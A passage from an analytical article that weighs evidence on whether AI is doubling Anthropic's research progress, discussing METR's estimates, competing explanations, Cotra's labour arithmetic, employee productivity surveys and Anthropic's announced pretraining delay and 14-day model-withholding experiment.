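| A jump at Mythos, then a new slope (dprkay) | 1.63x | Yes, but without an interval | Not on the central estimate |
| The same, with the new slope ten weeks later (dprkay) | 1.69x | Yes, but without an interval | Not on the central estimate |
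| Models from all developers (METR) | 1.4x | Probably | No, unless other developers' scores are inflated |
| METR's lowest and highest alternatives | 1.1x and 2.9x | Barely, or clearly | No, or yes |
| Epoch's industry trend for reasoning models | GPT-6 Astra 2 points above a forecast of 165.3 | No clear change | No |

Every estimate of Anthropic's own progress is above 1, so the evidence for a speedup is much stronger than the evidence for a doubling. None of the rows gives evidence about the cause.

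### Why progress sped up

The policy's second condition, as Cotra summarises it, is that AI is a plausible cause of the doubling. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. With a speed-up of 1.9x, the extra growth is 0.9 times the old rate, and AI would contribute 0.72 times the old rate. AI alone would then have produced a speed-up of 1.72x, and the other causes alone 1.18x. This would fall short if AI had to account for a full doubling, but the plausible-cause condition is much easier to satisfy.

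METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute is growing, but it also grew in the earlier period, and the baseline already includes steady growth. Excluding compute removes the most obvious alternative to AI as the explanation, though several others remain.

nostalgebraist's explanation is one of them. He asks why Anthropic's change of slope should not be the same speed-up that OpenAI had in 2024, from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving a year later. OpenAI's growth roughly doubled when coding agents were too weak to have been the cause. If that could happen without help from AI in 2024, a similar change at Anthropic is not in itself a sign that AI is doing the research.

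METR's evidence is consistent with nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and late adoption of a known technique could be one of them. They disagree about why growth has stayed fast. Rodriguez explains that, in METR's view, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot account for how long it has lasted. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's growth stayed fast after 2024, which weakens this argument. A new training method can keep producing gains for as long as a developer can scale it up.

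Excluding compute does not entirely answer him either, because a company can expand reinforcement learning by moving compute from pretraining, without increasing total training compute any faster than before. METR saw compute figures for each area, so it may have ruled this out, but the published finding is about the growth of total training compute.

The two explanations predict different growth in 2027. If growth sped up only because Anthropic was late to reinforcement learning, it should settle at the new rate and eventually slow as that method reaches its limits. If AI is driving the acceleration, growth should keep getting faster as the models improve. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, which favours AI as the cause, but the public version doesn't contain enough detail to judge how strong those signs are.

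Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model also said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That is twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and METR itself had criticised Anthropic's earlier survey partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

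Cotra checks the figure by working backwards from a doubling. If total growth in effective compute doubles while training compute grows as before, better methods have to supply all the extra growth. On a logarithmic scale:

required speed-up in methods = 1 + total growth / growth from methods

If methods normally supply half the growth, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments:

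research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of 4x to 9x when the acceleration begins. Her estimate rises to about 10x today, because researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each new one takes more work. That is close to the 12x that employees report.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends on the normal rate of algorithmic progress. The next table repeats the calculation for three of the published efficiency rates. It assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch estimates, and makes no allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

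| Normal efficiency growth per year | Required speed-up in methods | Required increase in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57x (Patel and Han) | 5.6x | 31x |
| 2.83x (the earlier standard) | 3.5x | 13x |
| 6x (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2.9x | 8x |

A reported 12x is consistent with a doubling in speed if efficiency normally grows about threefold a year, but is far too low if efficiency normally grows 1.57-fold a year. An error in the efficiency baseline can therefore change whether the survey answer seems to support a doubling or contradict it.

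Some of the people closest to the work favour explanations other than AI. dprkay counts 11 researchers quoted in METR's report, two of whom mentioned hiring, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favours a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. METR had access to that evidence and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Its judgement therefore deserves some weight, though METR called it substantially uncertain.

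### Anthropic's response

Cotra reports that by early November, Anthropic had told potential investors in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra judges that Anthropic has already met it. Given the table of baselines, that judgment is a reasonable reading of the policy, which counts expected doublings and plausible causes, but it does not show that the measured rate has doubled.

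Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied to METR on the day it published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its policy.

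According to Tech Trenches, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He also wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor. Anthropic could still have crossed the threshold, since AI can double the pace of research while people direct it.

Amodei also announced an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Withholding AI from researchers is in principle the most direct way to measure how much it helps, but the effect here would be far too small to detect in the index. If AI supplies 80% of the extra growth, losing all AI help for 14 days would reduce progress by only about 0.4 AECI points, and under the rule researchers can still use older models. Anthropic would therefore have to measure the research itself,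 for example by comparing how many experiments each team completes with and without the new model.
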